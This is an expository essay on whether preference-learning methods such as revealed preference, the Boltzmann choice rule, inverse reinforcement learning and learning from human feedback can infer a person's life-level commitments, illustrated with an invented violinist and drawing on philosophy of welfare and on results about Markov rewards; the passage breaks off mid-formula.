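# Can a Person's Values Be Inferred from Everyday Choices? Preference Learning and Commitments about a Whole Life

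## Learning values from choices

Preference learning means fitting a numerical model of what a person wants to records of their choices, ratings or actions. Economists have long done this with purchases. Computer scientists adopted the idea, and it is now used in many recommender systems, which pick a user's next video or song, and in much of the training of chat assistants. The records are mostly of everyday choices, which are frequent and low-stakes, such as how to spend an evening or which video to open. People also have life-level commitments, which are lasting stances on what their life should be about or what kind of person to be, and these affect many smaller choices. It is an open question how much about these commitments can be inferred from records of everyday choices.

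Suppose a month's record shows that Mara, an invented person, practised the violin on 24 evenings and watched a film on the other six. She may practise because she enjoys it, or because she means to be a musician and would keep practising even on evenings when a film would please her more. Can we infer her reason from the record, and does it matter which it is?

### Revealed preference

The oldest systematic attempt to infer what people want from their choices comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. In 1938 economists still relied on the concept of utility, or satisfaction, which most of them thought nobody could measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics and work only from observable choices. If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, her choice reveals a preference for x over y.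 Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal one for y over x at another time.

A made-up example illustrates the condition. In January, a violin lesson and a concert ticket cost 30 euros each, and Mara buys three lessons and one ticket. For the same 120 euros, she could have bought one lesson and three tickets. In February, lessons fall to 20 euros and tickets rise to 40. She buys one lesson and three tickets for 140 euros, although January's bundle would have cost only 100. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of the two bundles explains both purchases.

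*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains how later economists made the test stronger and more practical. In 1950, Houthakker extended the ban on reversals to whole chains of choices, such as x over y, y over z, and z over x. In 1967, Afriat adapted the test to the data researchers actually have, which is a finite list of purchases. He proved that such a list passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test exactly when the purchases maximise some utility function. An economist can then assign a number to each bundle so that the shopper never passed over an affordable one with a higher number. The programme had begun by rejecting utility, but it now had a method for building utility functions from data. Beck notes that economists now use this method to project from observed choices to unobserved ones.

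Opinions differ on what the numbers stand for. Some economists hold that a preference is just the pattern in a person's choices. Hausman (2012), who rejects this view, quotes the economists Gul and Pesendorfer as holding that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. If they are right, the question about Mara is empty, because there is no fact about what she prefers beyond the fact that she practises on most evenings.

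Beck argues against this view and restates two standard objections to it. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream, inferring that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will lead to bad predictions. To infer a preference from a choice, one has to know what the chooser thought she was choosing, and in Mara's case that includes what she thinks an hour of scales will lead to. The second objection is that a pattern cannot explain itself. "She practises because she prefers practising" is supposed to be informative, but it explains nothing if the preference is just the practising. Defenders of the view have replies, and economists who only want to forecast demand may not need causal explanations. But someone who asks why Mara practises already assumes that something beyond her record of choices explains it.

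Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, which are whatever ranking fits the choices, from mental preferences, which are the person's actual attitudes. In one of their examples, a decision maker who likes to take whatever is on top receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically, and takes A without opening either file. An observer assumes that the decision maker compared the candidates, and wrongly concludes that A seemed better. A consistency test would not catch this mistake, because nothing in the choice is inconsistent.

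### The Boltzmann rule

Machine learning makes that assumption an explicit part of the model. The learning system infers a reward function, which is a numerical score over states or outcomes that it attributes to a person. To do this, it needs a behaviour model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their choices. It then looks for a reward function that would make the observed choices likely.

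Strict maximisation makes a poor behaviour model, because a single off day would refute it. The usual substitute is the Boltzmann rule, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, state it, the probability of a choice c is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

Here U(c) is the utility the person expects from c, and β ≥ 0 sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1.

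Say that an evening of practice is worth 2 to Mara and a film 1, and that β is 1. The exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the probability that she practises is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. With β at 3 and the same utilities it rises to about 95%. Now run the rule the other way. Mara practised on 24 evenings of 30, which is odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The rule fits her record best when β times the gap in utility equals 1.39. If β is 1, practice beats the film by 1.39 points; if β is 2, by about 0.69. (Analysts commonly fix β by convention and read the utilities on that scale.)

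The rule is convenient, but there are also theoretical arguments for it. Of all the probability distributions that match certain features of the observed behaviour, it makes the fewest further assumptions. It also follows from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, by which adding a third option leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the first two unchanged. That is believable if the third option is dinner with friends, but much less so if it is a second film, which would presumably replace the first film and hardly ever the violin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that people depart from their best option in systematic ways, while the rule treats every departure as noise.

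### Two methods and their data

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this kind of inference to a person's own conduct. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The data are sequences of situations and the actions the person took in them. Because an action affects what happens later, the method scores it by the total reward it is expected to bring over time. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which is the limiting case of the Boltzmann rule as β goes to infinity. Later versions use a finite β, so they can allow for an evening when Mara makes a poor choice. In these versions, U(c) is the expected sum of rewards from taking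 action c and carrying on from there.

Some tasks nobody can demonstrate. A person cannot show a simulated robot with an inhuman body how to do a backflip, but can recognise a good one. That was the motive for Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who brought reinforcement learning from human feedback to large neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a program's attempts at a task, and asked which was better. A neural network assigned a predicted reward to every step in a clip. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums over the two clips; the model then gives the probability that the contractor prefers the first as

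exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

which is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β set to 1. Training adjusted the network until these probabilities matched the contractors' answers as closely as possible, while a second network learned to act so as to collect the predicted reward. The researchers made one concession to human frailty. They assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, so that even between a superb clip and a hopeless one the model never puts the probability of the right answer above 95%.

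The method required little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, and the experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Developers of chat assistants later applied the same method to text, using pairs of answers to a prompt instead of pairs of clips. Some newer techniques train directly on records of which answer someone preferred, without a separate reward network.

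For Mara, the two methods differ greatly in what they learn from. Inverse reinforcement learning would use what she does with her evenings, while learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of a machine's output. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task before they began, and the network learned the aim of that task. The contractors had no occasion to show what they themselves live for. They could also mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers then left that pair out of the data. Leaving it out does no harm when the subject is a robot's gait, but a person who cannot rank two ways of living has surely revealed something about her values.

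### What the field means by "values"

Researchers who use these methods often describe their aim as "value alignment", making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied what "values" means in that literature. They started from four much-cited papers on learning from human feedback or on the assistants trained with it, including the 2017 paper on video clips. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, and kept 94 after excluding those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

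By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% base values on principles. 87% use some form of utility maximisation.

The way the sample was gathered partly explains the figures on preferences and utility. Papers that descend from work on human feedback will mostly use preferences, because the method relies on them, and Smart and colleagues say that the share using utility maximisation is not surprising. A survey that began from work on machine ethics might have found more principles. The missing definitions are harder to explain by sampling, because the survey kept only papers that treat values as a central concern. However, the annotators agreed with each other only 75% of the time on definitions, against about 86% on preferences versus principles, so the figure is no more precise than "roughly four in five".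 The sample also ends in 2024.

Using preferences as a stand-in for a person's values is not necessarily a mistake, but it assumes that whatever matters about those values will show up in how she ranks options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They argue that preference is a "thin" concept, because it includes only the fact that she ranks one option above another and not her reasons.

### Why the reason could matter

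Mara's record doesn't show why she chose to practise. With β set at 1, practice comes out 1.39 points ahead of a film. She might enjoy practising that much more. Or she might enjoy it 0.61 points less than a film, but add 2 points because it brings her closer to being a musician. The Boltzmann rule predicts 24 evenings of practice in 30 either way. Real motives may be mixed, or shift during the month, and a longer record with more varied options might help to separate them. How much a record can reveal about motives is a question of identification, which has its own technical literature.

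For some purposes the total is enough, such as when an app only has to guess whether Mara will want her practice reminder tonight. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can learn from an expert's demonstrations to perform close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

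But copying is only part of what people want from a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists transfer as one of its attractions, because a record of behaviour can become useless after a slight change in the surroundings, while a compact statement of what the person is after continues to give guidance. When the surroundings change, the two Maras need different advice. Suppose she sprains her wrist and cannot play for six weeks. If she practised for enjoyment, a good assistant would suggest whatever she enjoys next best, perhaps more films. If she means to be a musician, it should probably suggest ear training and studying scores, even on evenings when she would find them dull. Or suppose someone offers her a game that makes playing the violin more fun but teaches her nothing. The first Mara should take it, while the second has reason to refuse. A system that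 had learned only "practice, plus 1.39" would recommend it to both.

Some philosophers think that what everyday options are worth to a person depends on reflection about their whole life, a claim one may call the dependence thesis. If they are right, the second Mara's 2 points are not a fixed quantity to be measured, because the worth of tonight's practice depends partly on thinking that she may not yet have done.

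## Deciding what is to be learned

Anyone trying to learn what practising is worth to Mara must first decide what "worth" means. It could mean the strength of her desire to practise, her approval of that desire, the place of practice in her plans, or what practising contributes to a good life for her, whether or not she has noticed. Philosophers developed these ideas mostly without machines in mind, and they lead to different answers even in ordinary cases. A designer who never chooses among them will probably end up with the strength of desires, because that is the easiest way to interpret the numbers the Boltzmann rule produces.

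### Wants about wants

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a film. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, some first-order desire. Frankfurt gave most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if she wants to feel their craving in order to understand it but has no wish to act on it.

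Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his inclinations he acts on. Frankfurt counted nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons, and thought adults could be wantons too.

Frankfurt's main examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire he acts on, even if he also has a desire to stop. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Suppose each takes the drug on 28 days out of 30, odds of 14 to 1. With β set at 1, the Boltzmann rule gives all three the same gap in utility, the natural logarithm of 14, or about 2.64 points in favour of the drug. That may be a fair measure of the craving, but it fails as a measure of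 what the unwilling addict values, and a system that acted on it would help satisfy a desire he wants to resist.

In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) named reason and love as the two sources of people's decisive motives. Love poses a problem for finding a person's values by asking her to deliberate, since people do not usually come to love something by reasoning about it.

A person can approve or disapprove of a want without considering her whole life. Mara might want to lose her craving for a cigarette only because she has guests tonight. Charles Taylor's 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?*, which builds on Frankfurt's, relates the judging of wants to the person's life. In what Taylor called weak evaluation, a person weighs the things she wants by how much she wants them and whether she can have them all, as when she chooses between a holiday in the north and one in the south. Here, wanting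 a thing is enough to make it good. In strong evaluation, she judges the wants themselves, in terms such as noble and base or brave and cowardly, and she can turn down something she badly wants because of the kind of person it would make her.

The two kinds of evaluation can lead to the same conduct. One man gives up rich food because its effects on his health would deprive him of other pleasures later, and another gives it up because he finds his lack of self-command degrading. If a pill cancelled those effects, the first man would have no reason left to abstain, but the second might still have one.

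### Plans

John Rawls gave a more ambitious account of how a whole life bears on its parts. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described a plan of life as a rational long-term scheme of ends. He argued that a person's good depends on the plan that would be most rational for her, which is the one she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. People settle their broad aims first and fill in the details nearer the time, so a plan need not specify what they will do on a particular day. On this view, the value to Mara of an evening's practice depends on the plan she would choose under those conditions, which may differ from any plan she has.

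Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, raises several difficulties for this theory. It is unclear what full information and full rationality amount to, or whether they would improve a person's preferences. The exercise could also give different results at 18, 50 and 85, because tastes change with age as well as with knowledge. His most important objection is to judging lives by how closely they resemble the ideal one. Suppose Mara's ideal life is a soloist's, and the next best life for her is keeping bees in the mountains. A mediocre career in an orchestra resembles the ideal much more closely than beekeeping, but it may be worse for her. A system that rewarded closeness to her ideal would steer her into the orchestra.

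Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) focuses on everyday plans, though its account applies as much to a career as to errands. People have little time to deliberate, so they settle some matters in advance. Their plans are partial at first, and they work out the means later. Once they have a plan, they tend not to reconsider it, and options that don't fit it don't occur to them.

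Counting choices can therefore overstate the evidence. If Mara decided on Monday to practise every evening this week, she does not compare the violin with a film on Thursday. She picks up the violin and perhaps wonders whether to begin with scales. Applying the Boltzmann rule to each evening separately treats Thursday as a new comparison, and so as new evidence, even though her 24 evenings of practice could come from only four or five decisions.

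The aims that people actually organise their lives around fall between errands and Rawls's rational schemes. In the online essay *The Life-Goals Framework*, Gloor distinguishes two ways of holding such aims. A person pursues a life goal for its own sake and with what he calls an "optimizing mindset", which means that she tries to keep the aim from changing, pursues it in all parts of her life, and looks for more efficient ways to achieve it. A life plan lacks this mindset and usually serves some need of hers, such as status or curiosity. His example is a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives at her hospital but does not plan how to save more over her career, or consider giving money to reduce poverty abroad. People who change a life plan can easily see the change as part of their development, whereas those who lose a life goal may later say that their past self feels like a different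 person.

Gloor admits that the distinction between life plans and life goals is not sharp, because people form and hold both through the same mental processes, but it is still useful. If music is a life plan that mainly satisfies Mara's wish for recognition, some other success might satisfy it as well, whereas if music is her life goal, no amount of recognition for something else will replace it.

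Some life goals can't be captured by a score. Gloor describes people whose aim is to live up to a role, such as being a good parent. Such a parent imagines a judge of character and wants to act each day in ways the judge would approve of. Gloor suggests that the judge's verdict may be closer to pass or fail than to a running total of points. The account is only a sketch, and he says he is not entirely satisfied with it. But if it is roughly right, a reward function that adds up points for acts such as reading bedtime stories has the wrong form, however well one chooses the points.

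### What is good for a person

A learner might try to learn what is good for Mara, which can differ from what she wants or intends. On simple desire-based theories of welfare, a person benefits whenever she gets what she wants, in proportion to how much she wants it. Raibley objects that, on many such theories, satisfying a compulsion to wash one's hands is as beneficial as realising what one cares about most. He argues instead that people do well mainly by realising their values through their own activity.

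To value a thing, a person must do more than want it. She must have a stable, favourable attitude to it for its own sake, and be disposed to see that attitude as part of who she is and wants to be. The attitude must shape her emotions and deliberation, and she must treat it as justifying what she does. She must also know well enough what the thing is. Raibley considers a man in the United States who wants loggers to stop clearing the Brazilian rainforest and identifies with that desire, but never acts on it. By this test, saving the rainforest is not among his values. This requirement should help anyone who works with records of behaviour, because a value in this sense leaves at least some traces in them.

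People's choices do not always show what is good for them. In the 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If news of torture makes someone miserable and she acts to stop it, she acts from sympathy, and success makes her feel better too. If the news does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, she acts from commitment. Commitment in Sen's sense can lead a person to choose what she expects to leave her worse off than some alternative. It need not concern a whole life, and keeping an inconvenient promise would count. A system that infers welfare directly from choices will record every such sacrifice as a gain.

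The size of the sacrifice depends on one's theory of welfare. Raibley imagines a 29-year-old dissident who values democratic reform above everything else and stages a protest that will put her in prison for years. In his view, the protest benefits her because through it she realises what she values most. But it is best for her only if it lets her realise her values as fully as possible over her whole life, and prison probably rules that out. Her choice is therefore a good guide to what she cares about but not to what is best for her. A designer has to decide which of these an assistant should serve, and a record of choices can't settle that question.

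*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) further divides what is good for someone into how well off she is at a given moment and how well a stretch of her life goes. One life might begin in hardship and rise to success and a peaceful retirement, while another goes from a blissful childhood to misery in old age. Even if the good and bad moments match exactly, most people would probably call the rising life better. If they are right, the value of a life is not the sum of the well-being in its moments.

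For Velleman, the difference depends on how the events in a life bear on each other, not just on their timing. He compares a politician whose years of toil end in an electoral victory with one whose toil ends when he wins the lottery and retires young. The two may be equally well off from one day to the next, but the victory makes the toil worthwhile, while the lottery win makes it unnecessary. He concludes that no formula based on the amounts and order of good moments could capture this difference. His argument rests on intuitions about cases, though he does not insist on any one of them. He needs only that such judgements are reasonable, because a strictly additive theory would rule them out in advance.

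Velleman's view gives the dependence thesis at most limited support, because he also denies that a moment is only as good as its share in the value of the life. A person lives through successive moments as well as leading a life, and what is good for her at a moment counts as good for her even if it adds nothing to the story of her life. An enjoyable film leaves Mara well off tonight, whatever it does to her career. Velleman contrasts people with a cow, which he assumes cannot think of itself as lasting through time. The cow has good moments but no interest in how they are arranged. People have interests of both kinds, and neither automatically overrides the other.

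### Three readings of the dependence thesis

Gloor describes in detail how thoughts about a life enter a small decision. He has to choose between a weekend of skiing and a cosy weekend at home. He pictures the fun, cold and queues of skiing, and the warmth of staying in along with the worry that he is not active enough. He also thinks the trip might add to his identity as someone whose life isn't boring. He considers only the few options that come to mind, and makes up his criteria as he goes. He says the choice is difficult because his motives conflict and he has to decide whether comfort matters more than an active life, not because he lacks facts about which weekend would be more pleasant. If he chooses skiing, he comes to see "warm and cozy" as "lazy and boring", and being cold as a chance to train his resilience.

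He calls this way of deciding "planning mode", and thinks that people choose careers and even life goals in the same way. His evidence is his own introspection, which may not hold for everyone. Still, the example raises the right question, which is how thinking about his life affected the worth of the weekend. Philosophers have no standard way of sorting the answers, but it helps to separate three: reflection may cause everyday valuations, give them authority, or partly constitute what an option is worth.

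On the causal reading, reflection changes what people want and what they notice. The thought of being an active person strengthens the wish to ski, much as coffee might strengthen a wish to get up and work. Bratman's account fits this reading, since plans keep some options from coming up. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, makes a related point about attention. Before he makes a witty remark to a colleague, he has adopted a policy of looking out for witty things to say, and that policy produced the remarks he chooses from. He thinks adopting the policy reveals more about him than picking the remark.

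Wants can still have definite strengths at a given time, and a learner can try to measure them, provided its designer expects them to shift when the person rethinks her life. If Mara gives up hope in June of becoming a musician, her choices in May will be a bad guide to what she wants in July. The designer should also not assume that she compared everything on the screen. If an app offers her forty films but she is only looking for one related to music, she may consider just two.

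On the authority reading, reflective endorsement determines which of a person's wants count, without changing the wants themselves. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is the clearest case. Taylor's strong evaluator also fits, because she can judge a powerful want to be unworthy of her. For Rawls, a person's rational plan of life determines what is good for her, even when her present wants oppose it. Bratman later described policies about which desires to treat as reasons, which bring his theory of planning closer to this reading. Raibley's account of valuing partly supports it, since a person must identify with an attitude before its object counts as one of her values. A learner then needs to know both how strong each want is and whether the person endorses it. Fitting the Boltzmann rule to the addict's choices yields only a single difference in utility, which does not separate the two.

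In 1975, Gary Watson asked why endorsement should have this power, since second-order desires are only more desires. A harder objection comes from Nomy Arpaly, whose cases Raibley discusses at length. Christine Korsgaard had described someone who sees a piece of cake, steps back from her desire, decides that the cake is not worth the calories, and walks away with a sense of dignity. Arpaly remarks that this could be the inner monologue of a woman with severe anorexia. The woman has reflected and approves of her restraint, but her approval may itself be part of the illness.

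Raibley responds by revising his theory to count health, happiness and sound judgement as parts of welfare in their own right, because a person's ability to realise her values depends on them. On this view, the woman still gets some benefit from doing what she values, but she also harms herself directly, and her life cannot be going very well even if she sincerely approves of it. The revision seems sensible, but it requires someone to judge from outside which of a person's endorsements come from a sound mind. For a system that learns from people, endorsement is strong evidence of what they value, but it doesn't settle what is good for them.

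The constitutive reading is the most radical of the three. It holds that reflecting on an option creates part of its worth. Before someone choosing how to spend a weekend thinks about it, there is no settled fact about how much an active life matters to that choice. Gloor comes close to this view. He writes that it is "not set in stone" whether a pull such as the need for adventure is a bias or a basic value, because this depends on the person's other motives and how she sees herself. Taylor similarly held that when a person puts her values into words, the words have to be faithful to her existing sense of what matters, but finding them also changes that sense.

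Edelman offers a more practical version. Someone opens up to a friend about a struggle, and the friendship grows closer, talking becomes easier, and the friend is unexpectedly helpful. If she concludes that honesty is part of what a good friendship is, rather than just a useful technique, she has made what he calls a constitutive judgement, and from then on she values an honest remark as part of the friendship. One of his tests is whether she would gladly let a clone do the thing for her. Most people would happily send a clone to a dull meeting but not to confide in a friend. Mara could apply the test to an hour of scales.

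However, Edelman allows that constitutive judgements can be wrong. If so, a person who makes one is at least partly finding something out, not simply creating value by deciding that it is there. The constitutive reading is probably believable only in a modest form, in which reflection may settle what was unsettled within limits set by what the person already cares about.

When a person has not made up her mind, a longer record of her choices does not bring a learner closer to the true number, because there is no true number yet. Asking her might produce one, but the question would partly shape it.

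Velleman holds that what an event contributes to a life depends on its relations to other events, which is a different claim from the constitutive reading. Some of those relations hold whatever the person thinks about them. The politician's victory follows years of effort even if he never reflects on his career. The person's outlook does matter in another of Velleman's examples, in which a couple come to regard ten troubled years of marriage as the foundation of their later happiness. But the happiness also has to come, and during those years it lay in the future. What Mara's evenings of practice contribute to her life depends on whether they turn out to be the start of a career or lead nowhere. She cannot know tonight which it will be. A system could at best forecast it, and would need more than her choices and answers to do so.

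### The case against bringing in the whole life

Many pleasures can be good for a person without being part of a story about her life. Raibley imagines someone who sees some nice-looking apples at a market, wants one, buys it and eats it. Surely this does her some small good, even though she has not endorsed her liking for apples or related it to what her life is about. A theory that required her to do so before the apple could be worth anything would be strange. Raibley accepts this as an objection to the simpler form of his own view, which counted only values.

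*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) compares two equally successful people who each drink a glass of red wine once a week for decades. One enjoys it a little less as the years go by and the other a little more, but the total pleasure is the same. Dorsey finds it implausible that this difference makes either life better. The same goes for a weekend with a great Friday followed by a hangover, compared with one that starts with the hangover and ends with a great Sunday. Order and narrative seem to matter for careers and marriages, but hardly at all for small pleasures like these.

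A defender of the dependence thesis can answer that the apple is harmless only because nothing in the person's life conflicts with it. Similarly, on Raibley's revised theory, satisfying a minor desire is good for someone only if it does not clash with her values and plans. For a recovering alcoholic, the weekly glass of wine is not just a minor pleasure. The answer is fair, but a defender who gives it concedes a good deal. If a person's life only sets limits on her small pleasures, then within those limits the value of the wine is the enjoyment she gets from it, and the ordinary methods of preference learning may estimate that well enough. They would also need some way to detect the limits.

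In *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999), Charles Larmore attacked the ideal of a planned life. He argued that philosophers from the ancient Greeks to Rawls have pictured a good life as one that a person directs by a rational plan, and that this leaves out the good that befalls people unexpectedly, which often changes their idea of what is worth having. A plan can include only what someone was able to imagine when she made it. Defenders of Rawls can reply that a plan of life leaves details open and can be revised. But Larmore also objects to the attitude of taking charge of one's life as a whole, which even a loose plan involves. Suppose a learning system had discovered the plan of life Mara had at 20 and used it to rank her options each evening. It would have had little reason to suggest the party where she met the friends who got her interested in folk music, which she now loves more than anything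 she had planned to play.

In *Ethics with Aristotle* (1991), Sarah Broadie made a related case against what she called the "Grand End" view, that a practically wise person has a comprehensive picture of the best life and works out each decision from it. Many readers have drawn this view from Aristotle's description of the practically wise person as someone who deliberates well about what promotes living well in general. Broadie rejected it both as a reading of Aristotle and as an account of how sensible people decide. A doctor, for example, starts from the aim of curing a patient, looks for a way to do it, and considers whether that way is acceptable in the circumstances. She may decide wisely all her life without ever having a general theory of the good life to report.

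If Broadie is right, Mara's particular judgements are better evidence of her values than her account of a good life, which is at most a summary of those judgements. This counts against deducing what practice is worth from that account, and against treating life-level commitments as premises from which everyday valuations follow. People can still have such commitments. Someone can be devoted to music, or to a sick brother, with no view about the best life for human beings.

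The last objection concerns additive theories of welfare, which hold that how well a life goes is the sum of how well off the person is at each time. Many people think Velleman's rising and falling lives refute these theories, but Dorsey disagrees. He accepts that the shape of a life can matter, and that it matters because a rising life is often a sign of valuable connections between events, especially those that make up a successful long-term project. But the argument against additive theories requires the further premise that these connections cannot affect how well off someone is at a particular moment, and Dorsey sees no independent reason to accept it.

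Suppose someone wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, the best-known individual award in American college football. The moment would be good for him but, Dorsey says, better for a player who had worked towards it for years. If the value of a moment already reflects its connections with the rest of the life, we can add up the moments and rank lives exactly as Velleman does. Dorsey claims only that the importance of a life's shape does not settle whether adding up is correct, and he takes no stand on that question himself.

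Dorsey's view helps machine learning less than it seems to. Inverse reinforcement learning usually scores a course of action by a sum of rewards, and Dorsey's view allows such a sum. But the reward for tonight would have to depend on Mara's past years of practice and what they lead to, and a learner whose data record only "violin, one hour" has no access to that. In defending addition, Dorsey also makes the worth of a single evening depend more on the rest of a life than Velleman does. That worth depends on how events are connected, though, and not on whether anyone has reflected on them.

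### Russell's definition of preference

Whether preference learning leaves out people's deeper values, as critics often say, depends on what "preference" means. Stuart Russell, who wrote an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, defines it very broadly in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In his definition, a person compares two films, each showing a future life she might lead in so much detail that watching it would be like living it. Her preference is the life she would choose, or indifference between the two. These preferences rank whole futures and cover everything a person cares about, including what happens to other people and what sort of person she becomes.

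Under this definition, commitments about a whole life count as preferences. The definition also separates the two Maras, even though their records are the same. The one who plays for enjoyment will rank a future with the fun but useless violin game above her present life, and the one who means to be a musician will rank it lower. Sen's commitments count too, since a person can prefer a future that is worse for her. If a system confuses the two Maras, the fault therefore lies in its data and its behaviour model, because it has seen only choices between evenings and not the choices between lives that the definition is about.

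Like Rawls's theory, the definition appeals to a choice that nobody ever makes, and Raibley's question about whether to ask at 18, 50 or 85 applies again. It also assumes that there is a ranking to find. Russell acknowledges that people do not always know their own preferences. He says he does not know whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people adore and others find revolting. He could find out by tasting it, but on the constitutive reading, Mara's uncertainty about how much music should matter to her is different, because there may be nothing yet for her to discover. Showing her the films could lead her to decide, and a different pair might lead her to a different decision.

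How much of this a designer needs to consider depends on what the system will do. An app that picks a time for Mara's practice reminder only needs to learn how strong her present wants are. One that chooses what she sees every evening for years also needs to learn which of those wants she endorses, or it may lead her to act on wants she rejects, as the unwilling addict's craving does. If she asks an assistant whether to leave her job and study the violin, the assistant should try to learn something like Russell's ranking of futures, and its designer should allow for the possibility that Mara has not finished forming that ranking.

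## Checking what everyday choices can reveal

Once a designer has decided what to learn about Mara, the next step is to check whether her choices could reveal it. A feature of her reward function is identifiable if the data and the learner's assumptions determine it uniquely, ignoring differences that do not matter for the intended use. For example, adding ten points to every option would not change what an assistant does. Differences that do matter can remain unresolved for several reasons. The form of the reward function may be unable to represent what Mara cares about. Her record may lack the choices that would distinguish one motive from another. And even someone who knew what she would do in every possible situation would still have to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it.

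### Two lives with the same total

In one hypothetical life, momentary welfare over four periods is 2, 4, 6 and 8. In another, it is 8, 6, 4 and 2. Anyone persuaded by Velleman's argument will allow that the rising life may be better. A learner that scores a life by adding up the welfare in each period gives both lives 20.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually adds a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for each period of delay. With γ at 0.9, the two lives score

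rising: 2 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.729 × 8 ≈ 16.3

declining: 8 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 2 ≈ 18.1

so the declining life wins. No other constant discount factor would put the rising life ahead, because discounting takes most from whatever comes last. Suppose Mara would choose the rising life, and a learner has to explain her choice with γ fixed at 0.9. It can treat the choice as a mistake, or it can give some lower level of welfare more points than a higher one, which is absurd.

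A simple fix is to let the reward depend on the period. If welfare counts once in the first period, twice in the second, and so on, the rising life scores higher, 60 to 40. But this weighting favours late happiness whatever came before it, and it fails when the value of what a person does later depends on what she did earlier.

Suppose Mara could be content as a violinist or as a beekeeper, but wants to stick with one of them. She ranks a life of violin and a life of beekeeping above both lives in which she switches halfway. Wanting one's life to be about something, whatever it turns out to be, is not an unusual wish. Let V₁ and V₂ be the points for violin in the first and second half of her life, and B₁ and B₂ the points for beekeeping. The two constant lives score V₁ + V₂ and B₁ + B₂, while the two mixed lives score V₁ + B₂ and B₁ + V₂. The constant lives have the same combined score as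 the mixed lives, so they cannot both score higher than the mixed ones, whatever points the learner assigns.

### Rewards that ignore history

A Markov reward depends only on the latest situation and action, not on how the person got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that assign an action to every state of the environment), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions a policy might produce. For each of the three, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward. One of their examples closely resembles Mara's wish. An agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. If the agent's state consists only of its position,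 no Markov reward ranks these four policies above all others.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in such tiny environments are a poor guide to how often human aims lack a Markov reward. A more useful result is an algorithm that determines whether a task in a finite environment has a Markov reward, and constructs one if it does. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. A designer who can write down which ways of living Mara would accept can therefore test whether a Markov reward is adequate.

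Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. They start from a person's preferences over histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of utility:

1. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness).
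2. Her rankings do not run in circles (transitivity).
3. Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not change their order (independence).
4. If she ranks three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one (continuity).

The fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference, is about placing the same event in front of two possible futures. This may leave the difference in value between the futures as it was, shrink it, or erase it, but may not enlarge or reverse it. A Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold. The utility of an event t followed by a history h is then

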